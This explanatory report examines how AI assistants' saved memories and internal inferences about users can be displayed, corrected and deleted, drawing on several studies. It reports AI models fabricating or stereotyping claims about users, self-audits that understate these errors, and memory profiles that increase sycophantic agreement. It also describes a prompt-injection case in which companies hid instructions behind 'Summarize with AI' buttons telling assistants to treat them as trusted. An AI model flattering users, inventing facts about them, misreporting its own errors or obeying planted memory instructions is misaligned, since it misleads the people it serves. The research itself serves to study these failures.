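Anthropic makes the strongest claim of completeness. Its *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* tells users that a list of topics in the settings contains everything Claude remembers. But on paid plans Claude can also search past chats, a feature with a separate switch. If Dana deletes a topic about the dog but keeps the chat, a search could find the dog again. So the list may be a complete record of Claude's memory but still omit information about Dana that Claude can use.

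Anthropic has changed what happens to Claude's memories when a user deletes a chat. In the older version of Claude's memory, which some business customers still have, deleting a conversation also removes it from the memory summary within 24 hours. In the new version, the memories stay until the user deletes them separately. Someone who learned how the old version worked could easily think that deleting a chat still deletes the memories from it.

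By default, Claude does not save topics such as health, religion or politics. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, users can turn these topics on, and then see a notice each time Claude saves one. Claude never stores some information, such as criminal history or immigration status. If the rules work as described, the lack of a health entry means Claude has not saved one. On Google's old ad-preference page, a missing health interest could also have meant Google had made the inference and hidden it.

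Copilot's list of saved memories leaves out some of what can affect its answers. According to Microsoft, a person's activity on Bing, Edge and MSN can also personalize Copilot, and this has a separate setting. Turning off saved memories does not delete the existing ones. The work version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, merges related memories and updates old ones itself. To fully delete something there, Microsoft tells users to delete the saved memory, then either turn off personalization from chat history, which deletes every inference Copilot has made from past chats, or contact their IT administrator. An employee who wants to remove one wrong inference without losing the rest would need the administrator's help.

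### What ChatGPT saved about 65 people

Dash and colleagues used Prolific to recruit 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly from Europe and the United States. About two-thirds were under 35, and nearly three-quarters were men. Each had had at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT. They used the GDPR's right of access to get copies of their chat histories, which they donated to the researchers.

ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memories about 65 of these people, an average of about 32 each. The researchers found the memories in the chat logs, which record each time ChatGPT writes to its memory, so they may include some that people later deleted or corrected. They also come from the older saved-memory system, so the results don't show how accurate the new summary is.

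The researchers report that ChatGPT created 96% of the memories on its own initiative. They counted a memory as requested if the message before it contained an expression such as "remember", "note that", "save" or "forget", and only 84 messages did. This method would miss a request phrased as "From now on, call me Sam". The expressions listed in the paper are also all English, while 30 of the 65 people mostly used other languages. The true share of requested memories could therefore be higher than 4%, though the method could also count a message containing "save money" as a request.

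Even so, ChatGPT probably saved most memories without being asked. OpenAI told users in its documentation at the time that ChatGPT might do this with useful details. In one test, the researchers wrote "I prefer work life balance", and ChatGPT saved it. *Dreaming* gives a somewhat different impression of the older system. It describes the system as relying on "strong cues" and gives an instruction to remember something as its example.

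### Health, desires and fears

Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to classify the memories by content, and 28% were labeled as containing personal data, such as names or details of someone's economic situation. Legally, personal data is any information about an identifiable person, which would include nearly all the memories, so the 28% is better understood as the share with particularly identifying details.

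GPT-4o also classified 151 memories (7%) under the GDPR's special categories, which include health (the most common), religion and sexual orientation. These memories concerned 35 of the 65 people. OpenAI had said that it trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asked. Even if all 84 detected requests were for sensitive memories, 67 sensitive memories would have no detected request. The exact number is uncertain, because GPT-4o's labels for the two kinds of personal data matched the researchers' labels only 74% of the time.

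GPT-4o labeled 52% of the memories as containing psychological information. The researchers' examples include a user's fear of failure in career decisions and feelings of loneliness despite having friends. An assistant's memory can clearly be more intimate than a list of advertising interests, but the researchers' definition also covers ordinary preferences and goals, so the 52% doesn't measure how many memories were as personal as these examples. Desires, the category that includes preferences and goals, appeared in 73% of the psychological memories, while emotions appeared in 14%. The labels were more reliable here, with about 93% agreement between GPT-4o and the researchers.

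Dash and colleagues also built a tool, Attribution Shield, to keep such information out of memory by rewriting messages so they reveal less about the sender. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a general question about strategies for quitting. In a test on about 36 messages, GPT-4o rated at least 94% of the rewrites as more private, and the researchers judged that about nine in ten still got a useful answer. The rewriting would be a drawback for people who want ChatGPT to remember their situation.

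### Does the conversation support the memory?

The paper's summary describes 84% of the memories as "directly grounded in user context", but the figure is the average share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's history. A memory can therefore score high even if nothing the user wrote supports it. For example, if Dana writes, "My friend has a dog. Which bed should I buy?" and ChatGPT saves "User has a dog", three of the memory's four words appear in Dana's message, a match of 75%.

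The match also depends on how much text the researchers searched. It was 47% when they searched only the latest message, 63% when they searched the user's messages in the conversation, and 84% when they added earlier memories, including those from other conversations. Many memories begin with "User", so earlier memories would supply that word even if they were about something else.

A better measure is GPT-4o's rating of whether each memory followed from the user's history. It rated 77% of memories as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. One memory rated as weakly supported was "User likes Nirvana", which ChatGPT saved after someone asked for "bands like Nirvana". Two of the researchers checked 50 memories and agreed with GPT-4o's ratings about 94% of the time.

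On this measure, about 185 of the 2,050 memories had little or no support, or roughly three per person. The true number could be lower, because GPT-4o could not see files people had uploaded, which may have contained the missing evidence. It could also be higher, because GPT-4o treated earlier memories as evidence. If ChatGPT wrongly saved "User has a dog" and later saved "User wants dog-friendly hotels", the first memory could make the second look well supported.

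### Supported memories can be false

A memory is *grounded* if the person's words support it, but it may still be false. For example, the person may have been writing a story in the voice of a dog owner, asking a question for a friend or exaggerating in a cover letter. "User is vegetarian" may have been true in March but false by June. A memory can also be true without being grounded, if ChatGPT guesses correctly.

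Audits of ad-preference pages asked people to rate the interests listed for them, but Dash and colleagues did not ask participants to rate ChatGPT's memories of them. GPT-4o found 91% of those memories supported, while people themselves found 38.6% of their Facebook interests relevant, so the two figures don't show that ChatGPT is more than twice as accurate. ChatGPT's memories may well be more accurate, since people usually state facts about themselves more directly to an assistant than to an advertising network. Finding out would require showing people the memories stored about them and asking which are true. Researchers could mix in a few of other people's memories to catch participants who approve everything, much as Caravaca and colleagues did with nonsense interests.

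### Guessing from three facts

Over-inference means attributing something to a user that their words do not support. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) measured it in 12 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They gave the models three facts about each of 150 invented people. One of these people was a software engineer in Seattle who had gone rock climbing and whose cat had knocked over a cup of coffee.

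Each model then did six tasks for each person, such as choosing a birthday gift. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, labelled 143,616 claims from the answers as grounded, reasonable inferences, stereotypes or fabrications, and the researchers counted the last two as over-inference. For example, saying that a software engineer has a "modern and functional" apartment is a stereotype. A human who checked 400 claims agreed with Claude 95% of the time about which were over-inference.

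Each model over-inferred in 35% to 49% of its claims, with an average of 41.6%. The rate varied more by task than by model.

| Task | Stereotypes | Fabrications | Total over-inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a birthday gift | 8.8% | 18.3% | 27.0% |
| Write a dating profile | 4.5% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Plan a weekend away | 10.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| Say what stresses the person most | 9.1% | 30.7% | 39.8% |
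| Write a letter of recommendation | 7.8% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Describe the person's home | 19.8% | 38.0% | 57.8% |

(The paper's abstract gives the top of this range as 59%.)

The judge counted an unsupported claim as over-inference even if it was true of the invented person, so a rate of 42% does not mean that assistants get 42% of things about their users wrong. Some tasks also require guessing, and the models had instructions to be "specific and personalized". A user who tells an assistant three unrelated facts and then asks it to imagine their apartment knows that the answer will be invented. Invented achievements in a recommendation letter are more worrying, because an employer could believe them.

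The models did much better when the researchers asked them to list what they could infer from the three facts. The judge rated only 0.7% to 4.6% of those inferences incorrect. The comparison is rough because being incorrect is not the same as over-inferring, but listing inferences is much closer to writing a memory page than describing an apartment is. The result is also consistent with GPT-4o rating most of ChatGPT's saved memories as supported. An assistant could therefore keep a fairly accurate page and still write unsupported things about the user in its answers.

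An assistant that learns from its own answers as well as from the user's messages could also store those guesses in its memory. Sun and colleagues did not test this.

### Asking a model to check itself

One remedy is to have the assistant review its own claims and remove the unsupported ones, which requires it to identify them correctly. Sun and colleagues asked each model to label the claims in its own answers and compared those labels with the judge's. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the lowest over-inference rate by its own labels (13.0%) but the highest by the judge's (48.7%). Kimi-K2.5 had the highest rate by its own labels (58.2%), compared with 43.1% by the judge's.

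Among the 12 models, those that reported less over-inference tended to have more of it. The rank correlation was −0.60, where −1 would mean the two orders were exactly reversed. With only 12 models the estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, which includes no relationship. The researchers call the result exploratory. They suggest that some models label claims more strictly, so a high score may reflect strict labelling more than bad behaviour. A company could make its assistant look safer by using a model that labels its own claims leniently.

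Self-checks were more useful for comparing answers from the same model. Given one random answer from the half of a model's answers with more over-inference and one from the other half, the model's own audit gave the worse answer a higher score 58% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would do so 50% of the time. An assistant could use such checks to decide which memories to ask the user about. Sun and colleagues also recommend recording whether the user stated each memory or the model inferred it and, if inferred, from what. If Dana's page had "Has a dog (inferred from a question about dog beds)", Dana could see the mistake and its cause.

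### How stored inferences grow

In a small pilot, Sun and colleagues had the models keep a memory of two invented people over eight rounds of conversation. The average number of inferred attributes rose from 18.5 after the first round to 125 after the eighth for GPT-5.5, and from 15.5 to 104.5 for Claude Opus 4.6. It stayed at about 15 for GPT-5.4-nano, a smaller model.

The instructions encouraged this growth by telling the models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. Some of the 125 attributes were also reasonable inferences rather than mistakes. More troubling, the researchers found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because the person later contradicted it. GPT-5.5 inferred an "urban professional lifestyle" in the second round and kept it even after the person described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun" in the seventh. Two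 people are too few to show how often this happens, and commercial assistants may manage their memories differently.

If an assistant stored 125 inferences, a short summary could not list them all, and checking a full list would take about six minutes at three seconds per entry. OpenAI's new memory is supposed to reduce this work by updating itself, but users then have to trust that the updates are right.

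### OpenAI's own scores

OpenAI tested how well ChatGPT's memory recalls facts about the user, follows the user's preferences, and accounts for the passage of time. Factual recall in these tests rose from 41.5% with the 2024 system to 82.8% with the 2026 one, according to Inbenta's *OpenAI ChatGPT Dreaming V3 Doubles Memory Recall, Rolls Out to All Users* (2026). *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory System with “Dreaming” Architecture to Cut Stale Context* gives 67.9% for the 2025 system. On questions where the passage of time matters, the score rose from 9.4% in 2024 to 75.1% in 2026, according to AI Tool Briefing's *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul*.

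These are large improvements, particularly for information that goes out of date. ChatGPT still failed about one in six of the recall questions and one in four of the time-sensitive ones. The scores also don't measure how accurate the summary is. OpenAI says it tests recall by asking for something that depends on a fact about the user, such as which camera they own, and checking whether ChatGPT uses that fact correctly. An assistant that recalled the right camera could pass even if it had also stored ten false guesses. A system could also recall more facts without showing more of them in its summary.

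### Using the page and testing deletion

In Dash and colleagues' data, 25 of the 65 people with saved memories had asked ChatGPT at least once to remember, change or forget something. They made 84 such requests, about one for every 270 messages in the conversations where ChatGPT saved memories. These people were regular users, so the share may be lower among people who use ChatGPT less. The researchers counted only requests made in chats, so they would have missed anyone who read or deleted entries on the memory page.

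Neither Dash and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues tested whether deleted information stops affecting an assistant's answers. The companies' help pages explain what a deletion is meant to do, but outsiders could run a fairly simple experiment to check whether it does. Researchers would set up many identical accounts and mention owning a dog on most of them. They would then delete only the saved memory on some of those accounts, delete both the memory and the chat on others, and delete nothing on the rest. After waiting for the deletions to take effect, they would ask every account for hotel suggestions and count the dog-friendly ones.

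If deletion works, the accounts with both the memory and the chat deleted should get the same hotel suggestions as accounts that never mentioned a dog. The researchers should ask about hotels before asking "Do I have a dog?", because an assistant could answer no and still choose hotels for a dog owner.

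## Can an assistant's internal model of the user be displayed?

Researchers have built a working display of an open language model's internal model of the user, but by December 2026 no major assistant seemed to offer one. An assistant's language model holds information about the user in its activations, the thousands of numbers it computes at each step while it reads a conversation and writes a reply. This information is separate from the memories the assistant saves as text. It can include guesses about the user's age, gender, education or wealth that don't appear on any memory page but can still affect the answers.

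Users do not have to state these traits for a model to infer them. *Language Models Model Us* (winter 2023–24) reports that GPT-3.5 accurately inferred demographic facts about people from their essays alone. Yan, Wu and Le found in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) that small cues, such as mentioning a Kwanzaa celebration or writing "no cap", shifted models' recommendations towards the group that people associate with the cue. A signal in the models' activations tracked the size of the shift, and the researchers could use that signal to suppress the shift.

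### TalkTuner

In 2024 Yida Chen and colleagues built TalkTuner, a chatbot with a dashboard next to the conversation that displayed the model's inferences about the user. It ran on Meta's Llama-2-Chat, whose activations anyone can read.

To train the dashboard, the researchers needed conversations with users whose traits were known, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users with a particular age, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status. They ran each conversation through Llama-2-Chat, added an unfinished sentence such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the activations at that point.

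They then trained a *probe* for each trait. A probe is a small classifier that scores each possible answer, such as "adult" or "older adult", by multiplying each number in the activations by a weight and adding up the results. Training adjusts the weights until the right answer usually gets the highest score. TalkTuner's probes were right 94–98% of the time, depending on the trait.

Researchers can also use the same probe weights to change the model's guess about the user, which they call *steering*. Adding the weights for "older adult" to the model's activations shifts them towards the pattern that the probe classifies as an older adult, and the model then writes its answer from the altered activations. The TalkTuner team trained a second set of probes for steering, which identified the traits slightly less accurately but steered the answers better. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek,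 Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) cites the TalkTuner study as evidence that a model gives longer and more detailed answers to users it infers are men than to users it infers are women.

The dashboard showed a guess for each trait with a confidence percentage, and updated these as the conversation went on. Users could also lock a trait at a value they chose, which steered later answers.

Nineteen people tried the system. They liked seeing the guesses and felt more in control. The dashboard also helped them find biased answers, since they could change one trait and ask the same question again. But they used it because researchers had asked them to, and the experiment with editable news profiles showed that feeling in control is weak evidence of better results.

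### Reading the model or reading the conversation

If a user mentions grandchildren and a pension, a reader can guess their age without looking at the model's activations. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how far such clues could explain TalkTuner's accuracy. Garg trained classifiers using only counts of short text sequences in the same conversations. They were right 92–98% of the time, about as often as the probes, and did just as well with only the user's side of the conversation. Their accuracy fell to 76–90% when Garg trained them on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested them on ones written by Llama-2-Chat, so some of their success probably came from how each model tends to write such users.

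Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy can neither establish nor rule out an internal user model. The role-played users revealed their traits so clearly that a probe could hardly do better than predictions made from the text alone. This comparison does not address the steering results, which are separate evidence.

Users' traits are harder to infer from real conversations than from made-up messages. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, trained one set of probes on made-up messages that began with an obvious cue about the user, and another on real conversations and adversarial prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1 that weighted each category equally, the first set scored 0.98–0.99 on similar messages but only 0.39–0.43 on real conversations, where the second set scored 0.70–0.72. A dashboard that worked well on invented users could therefore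 fail on real ones. TalkTuner's role-played conversations were less artificial than these messages, so its probes might do better, but the comparison did not include them.

In this test, a reading counted as correct if it matched the model's own answer to a multiple-choice question about the user, whether or not that answer was true. That is the right standard for judging whether a display faithfully shows the internal user model.

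### Why a readable guess may not matter

Suppose Dana asks an assistant for a cheap dog bed as a gift, and later asks where to stay in Lisbon. The dashboard lists Dana's income as probably low, and the assistant suggests a hostel. Dana locks the trait at "middle income" and asks again. The table gives invented numbers for two possible results.

| | Before | After, if the guess affects the answer | After, if it does not |
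|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed chance of low income | 70% | 5% | 5% |
| Displayed chance of middle income | 25% | 90% | 90% |
| Displayed chance of high income | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that the assistant suggests a hostel | 60% | 15% | 60% |

Dana sees the same change on the dashboard either way, but in the last column the correction has no effect on the advice.

That could happen because the activations also record that Dana asked for something cheap. If low-income users in the training conversations often asked for cheap things, the probe can learn to infer income from that record. The model may suggest a hostel because of the word "cheap", without using any estimate of income. The probe's reading is then based on real information in the activations, and may even be right about Dana's income, but changing that reading leaves the cause of the suggestion in place. Ad labels that describe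 a person's activity without affecting which ads they see have the same weakness.

Changing a model's guess about the user and checking whether its answers change is therefore a stronger test than reading the guess accurately. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies both tests. It determines what a model has inferred from the model's answers to questions that depend on a user's trait. If someone asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, it has treated the user as living in Japan. A reading is *consistent* if it matches such behaviour, and it gives *control* if changing it changes the behaviour.

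Their readings came from decoders, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. One decoder read a single middle layer and another read all of them, and they were about equally good at reading traits. The researchers then adjusted the activations until each decoder reported a different trait. The model's answers mostly changed to match when they used the all-layer decoder, but much less when they used the single-layer one. A dashboard built on the single-layer decoder would often have shown Dana that a correction had worked when it had done little to change the advice.

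Steering can also mislead. If the answers don't change, the guess may still have been affecting them through a layer the researchers didn't alter. A change in the answers shows that the altered activations can affect them, but does not show that the original guess was doing so. Any large enough change to the activations can also disturb the answers, so researchers need to compare steering with a change of the same size in a random direction.

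### Fixing one trait can change others

Holmov and colleagues made that comparison on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They first trained a method to compress the activations from a conversation into 128 numbers, a thirty-second of the original size. They added these numbers to the activations of a copy of the model that had not seen the conversation, and adjusted the compression until the copy gave the same answers about the user as the original model.

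On Llama 3.1, steering with these numbers changed 78% of the model's multiple-choice answers about the targeted trait. Steering the full activations in the usual way changed 21%, and a random push changed 13%. The advantage was smaller on the other two models. The method also changed responses to ordinary requests, such as the main character of a story and a film recommendation.

But on Llama, the same steering also changed an average of 37% of the answers about the study's other 12 traits, or between four and five answers. If Dana corrected only income, the model's guess about Dana's education or politics might also change. Some of this may be reasonable, because income and education are related, but Dana would not have asked for it and would not notice it if the dashboard showed only income.

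A model may not have one settled guess about the user to display. When Holmov and colleagues averaged the compressed numbers across conversations, the result corresponded to a middle-income European man in all three models, though with low confidence. Choi and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 models almost always made the main character a woman when asked to write a story about the user. The two studies used different conversations and methods, which may explain the difference. Still, a dashboard that displayed "male" could match the model's answer to a direct question but not the gender it would give the user in a story.

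An assistant's guesses about the user also change during a conversation. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* studied how a small Llama model encoded the user's age when a new user took over. If the change was announced in the conversation, the model's guess switched immediately. Otherwise, the switch usually took about one turn. If Dana's flatmate borrowed the account, a dashboard would need to update as the model's guesses changed.

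### When the user has already said

Dana could also correct the assistant by typing "I have a middle income". Neplenbroek and colleagues tested how well models retain such statements, using 14,000 simulated conversations with three open models. Some simulated users began by stating their age, gender, race or socioeconomic status, while others gave no such information. Over six rounds, each user then asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some topics were neutral, and others fitted a stereotype about a group.

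The researchers trained their probes only on the users' introductions, so the probes could not learn to treat a stereotyped hobby as a sign of gender. This avoids much of the problem Garg found in TalkTuner's conversations. When users had said nothing about their traits, all three models still inferred traits, especially gender and race, from the stereotyped topics.

When the topic was neutral, the models' inferences mostly matched what users had said about themselves. But stereotypes overrode some of these statements, and all three models made inferences about gender that contradicted them. In one conversation, Gemma 2, a Google model, inferred that a man was a woman after he talked about hobbies such as clothing design. Steering moved the inferences back towards the stated identity, so for these models, a control that acted on the activations could correct a mistake that the user's statement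 had not prevented. All three are small models from 2024, and newer assistants may be less likely to override such statements.

### Asking the assistant what it has inferred

A simpler display would be the assistant's own answer to "What have you inferred about me?", but that answer may be incomplete. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that some models would not state a trait when asked directly, even though the user had mentioned it earlier and the activations still encoded it.

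Choi and colleagues compared their decoder with asking the model directly, using real conversations from users who had reported their gender in a survey. With the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the decoder named the right gender 61% of the time, and asking the model did so 56% of the time. With the 70-billion-parameter version, the decoder was right 47% of the time, while asking was right 26% of the time with an open question and 6% with a multiple-choice question. Guessing between two genders would be right about half the time, so the very low scores probably reflect a tendency to avoid naming a gender more than a lack of information. The researchers suggest that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable, but they compared only two models.

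The decoder's scores also look poor, but they measure agreement with the truth, and the model's guess may have been wrong. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the decoder agreed with the gender revealed by the model's behaviour 73% of the time. This figure is more relevant to a dashboard, but it would still leave about a quarter of the readings wrong. Holmov and colleagues' method can't show whether a model's statements match its internal guesses, because they trained it to reproduce the model's own answers about the user.

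The reasoning that many assistants write before they answer could also reveal how they are treating the user. In 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this in *User awareness in frontier models* with much newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. They gave the model a user's name, email address and occupation or employer, then asked the same questions for different users. For example, they asked Claude what it would do in a dilemma and how confident it was that it would act that way.

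Claude's confidence was 1.4 percentage points lower on average when the user was a well-known figure in AI than when the user was an ordinary person. It was 5 points lower when the user was Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training at Anthropic. Of 24 models compared, 22 gave lower confidence when the user was Askell, and the difference was statistically significant for 16.

In the main experiment, a judging model found that Claude's reasoning explicitly mentioned the user's identity in only 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84%). The researchers could read only summaries of Sonnet's reasoning, which may have left out some references. But similar shifts in confidence remained when they turned reasoning off, so the identity could affect answers without passing through written reasoning. Gemini 3.5 Flash mentioned the user's identity in 63% of its reasoning, while the latest GPT and Claude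 models did so in less than 3%.

These effects are small, and the researchers concentrated on tasks where a pilot had already found an effect. More objective tasks tended to show none. But the result shows that even a perfect memory page, with Dana's name and job listed correctly, might not reveal that those details had changed an answer.

### Readings of Claude's activations

Outsiders can't build a TalkTuner for ChatGPT or Claude, because the companies don't give them access to the activations. Anthropic has studied Claude's activations itself, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one method. One model learned to describe the activations in words, and another learned to rebuild them from the description alone. Both were rewarded more when the rebuilt activations were closer to the originals.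 The descriptions included traits of the user, such as gender or occupation, when the conversation contained enough clues.

The team used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one case it replied in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The message mentioned vodka, but Claude still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". The descriptions led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

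The descriptions can also contain invented details. A description of a text about a royal dynasty, for example, might include a king who never appears in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. The researchers therefore treat the descriptions as leads to check by other means.

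Choi and colleagues mention that their decoders might one day be used in displays for users. An Anthropic researcher who sees a surprising description can look for its cause in the training data. Dana could not check a display this way, and could easily mistake an invented detail for something the assistant had inferred.

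## Which differences between ad profiles and AI assistants matter?

Evidence from advertising probably understates the accuracy of facts that people tell an assistant directly, and how well people can correct them. It is a poor guide to the harm a stored profile can do, because memory can make an assistant too ready to agree with users. Much of the evidence applies directly to assistants funded by advertising, as ChatGPT is for many of its free users.

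### What people tell an assistant

An ad network that records Dana's visit to a pet shop has to guess the reason for it. An assistant may not have to guess, because Dana might tell it, "I don't have any pets, but my friend just adopted a dog." Error rates for ad interests should therefore be a poor guide to the accuracy of facts that people state outright. Dash and colleagues found that the user's history supported most of ChatGPT's memories, which is consistent with this, though a supported memory can still be false.

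Assistants also guess, and their guesses may be no better than an advertiser's. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 students at American colleges, who sent an average of 90 messages each. Two models then described each student's political views from the conversations. The students rated Claude Sonnet 4's descriptions somewhat accurate in 45% of cases and GPT 4.1 Mini's in 71%. These figures are low partly because the models sometimes declined to guess.

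In Pew's 2018 survey, 59% of Facebook users said their ad categories described them at least somewhat accurately. The survey and the study of the models measured different things, so they can't show whether Facebook's or the models' inferences were more accurate. But they give no reason to assume that an assistant's inferences are much more accurate than an advertising profile.

Some of what an assistant remembers may not come from the user. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers reported that companies had put hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons for assistants to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend its products first. According to CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026), the researchers found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies. Naidu's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*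 (2025) points out that Facebook's privacy policy also covers what other people tell Meta's AI about a user. If Dana's friend tells Meta's AI that Dana loves dogs, Dana may never learn where the idea came from.

### Editing text that the model reads

Deleting "Pets" from an ad profile changes the ads only if the system uses that label. An assistant usually uses a saved memory more directly. According to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), many assistants insert the stored memories as text before the user's question. If Dana deletes "Has a dog", the model no longer receives that sentence.

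Pulipaka and colleagues also found that changing the text of the memories changes the answers. They gave 18 models sets of memories about a user, each with a question from an unrelated part of the user's life, and counted how often the memories distorted the answer. When they replaced each set with memories from a randomly chosen test case, the failure rate fell to between a half and a twelfth of its original level. Outside auditors of ad profiles could rarely test a label's effect so directly, because they couldn't swap the labels.

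The advantage disappears if Dana's old chats and files, or the model's activations, carry the same information. Plain-language profiles for recommenders have the same weakness when the recommender also uses a separate record of the user's behaviour.

An outdated fact can also stay in memory. In one test case in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026), a system answering a question retrieved one correction and four records derived from the outdated answer. The model still answered correctly. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an AI agent that kept written notes on its surroundings. The agent corrected a mistake about which room it was in, but later got its location wrong again. A false claim about the contents of a pot stayed in the notes through the same update and eventually disappeared without being corrected.

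Commercial assistants have had similar trouble. CJR reports that Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology found in July 2025 that chatbots sometimes brought back deleted memories. The companies have since changed their memory systems. These cases show that a correction can fail, but not how often.

The weak results for Facebook's "See less" control are therefore a poor guide when an assistant holds a fact only in a saved memory, but a better one when it can also find the fact elsewhere.

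### Objecting in the conversation

People who wanted to correct an ad profile had to find a settings page, often long after seeing the ad. If an assistant writes "Since you have a dog, try this hotel", a user can reply "I don't have a dog" and get a new answer at once. There is some evidence from YouTube that convenience matters, since Mozilla's volunteers gave about twice as much feedback when each video had an extra button. Some people in Dash and colleagues' study also used the chat to manage what ChatGPT remembered, although many of their requests may not have been corrections.

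Dana can object to a mistake only if it is visible. Zhong and colleagues found that a user's identity could slightly change an answer without the model mentioning it, and a false memory could probably do the same. Dana would then be in much the same position as someone who sees an ad with no explanation.

A user's correction may also not last. The assistant could follow it for the rest of the conversation without changing the saved memory, or save it without removing the old fact. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that small models from 2024 sometimes made inferences that contradicted what a user had said a few turns earlier. So people will probably correct more visible mistakes than the advertising record suggests, but that record offers little evidence about whether the corrections will last.

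### Planting a fact and correcting it

Researchers could test both editing and objecting by extending the deletion experiment described earlier. They would tell an assistant something false, correct the error in different ways, and compare the assistant's later answers with answers from an account that never had the false information. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026) uses a similar method on AI agents, updating or deleting one remembered fact while keeping the question the same. To delete a fact, the test removes every record that supports it.

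Suppose researchers set up 2,000 accounts in five groups of 400. In four of the groups, they mention owning a dog in an ordinary chat and check that the assistant has saved it. A week after the corrections, they open a new chat on every account and ask for a hotel in Lisbon. The results in the table are invented.

| Group | Answers recommending a dog-friendly hotel | Difference from "never mentioned a dog" | Share of the effect removed |
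|---|---|---|---|
| Never mentioned a dog | 8% | – | – |
| Mentioned a dog, no correction | 48% | 40 points | 0% |
| Corrected it in a chat | 18% | 10 points | 75% |
| Deleted the saved memory | 28% | 20 points | 50% |
| Deleted the memory and the chat | 9% | 1 point | 98% |

The false fact raised the share of dog-friendly recommendations by 40 percentage points. Objecting in a chat removed three quarters of that increase. Deleting only the saved memory removed half, which suggests that the assistant was also using the old chat.

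The groups need to be large. With 400 accounts in each, the 95% confidence interval for the 10-point difference that remains after an objection runs from about 5 to 15, so the correction was clearly incomplete. With 40 accounts in each, the interval would run from about −5 to 25, and the researchers couldn't tell whether any difference remained. Even with 400, the 1-point difference in the last row could be as large as 5 points, an eighth of the original effect.

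The objection itself might cause some of the remaining difference, because it contains the word "dog". One of the film recommenders that Zhou and colleagues tested favoured topics that people had asked to avoid. The researchers should therefore add a sixth group that never claimed to have a dog but said "I don't have a dog". If 12% of that group got dog-friendly hotels, then 4 of the 10 points would come from mentioning dogs and 6 from the false fact.

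Real users also tell an assistant many other things after a correction. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) places one correction among as many as 511 other updates, and researchers could similarly add unrelated chats to some of the accounts. They should also repeat the hotel question after a month to check whether the dog reappears in the answer, as the location error reappeared in *KEEPER*.

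If the corrected accounts matched the ones that never mentioned a dog, corrections to assistants would work better than the evidence from advertising suggests. If objections worked in the same chat but not in new ones, the ease of objecting would matter much less than it seems to.

### Memory and agreeable answers

A wrong interest in an ad profile usually leads to a dull ad. An assistant that wrongly believes Dana has a low income might recommend a worse hotel, and an agent with permission to spend money might book it. The most direct evidence that the stakes are higher for assistants concerns *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it shouldn't.

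Jain and colleagues tested this with the conversations they had collected from the 38 students. They adapted ten personal dilemmas from Reddit forum posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each dilemma ended with a question like "Was I wrong?" Five models answered without any information about a student, then with a student's past conversations, and then with a memory profile that a model had distilled from those conversations. GPT-4o classified an answer as sycophantic if the answer did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong, and its labels matched the majority of three human judges about 82% of the time.

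| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with past conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

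Gemini took the person's side in about 30 of every 100 answers without a memory profile and roughly 75 with one. On three of the five models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it summarized.

The profile's contents may not have caused all of this. The researchers gave the models the profile along with an instruction to personalize the answer, and they suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. Giving models the same instruction with an empty profile, or another student's, would help separate the two effects. Llama also became 15 points more sycophantic after reading unrelated conversations with nothing about the student, so some models may become more agreeable when given more text. The researchers built the profiles themselves because they could not test commercial assistants' memory features.

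*Recalling Too Well* (2026) also points to memory as a cause of sycophancy. It compared three memory systems with models that read the earlier chats directly, and found more sycophancy with the memory systems. The step that extracts memories from chats substantially increased sycophancy. One possible reason is that a summary may keep "User believes the diet works" but leave out the doubts the user expressed.

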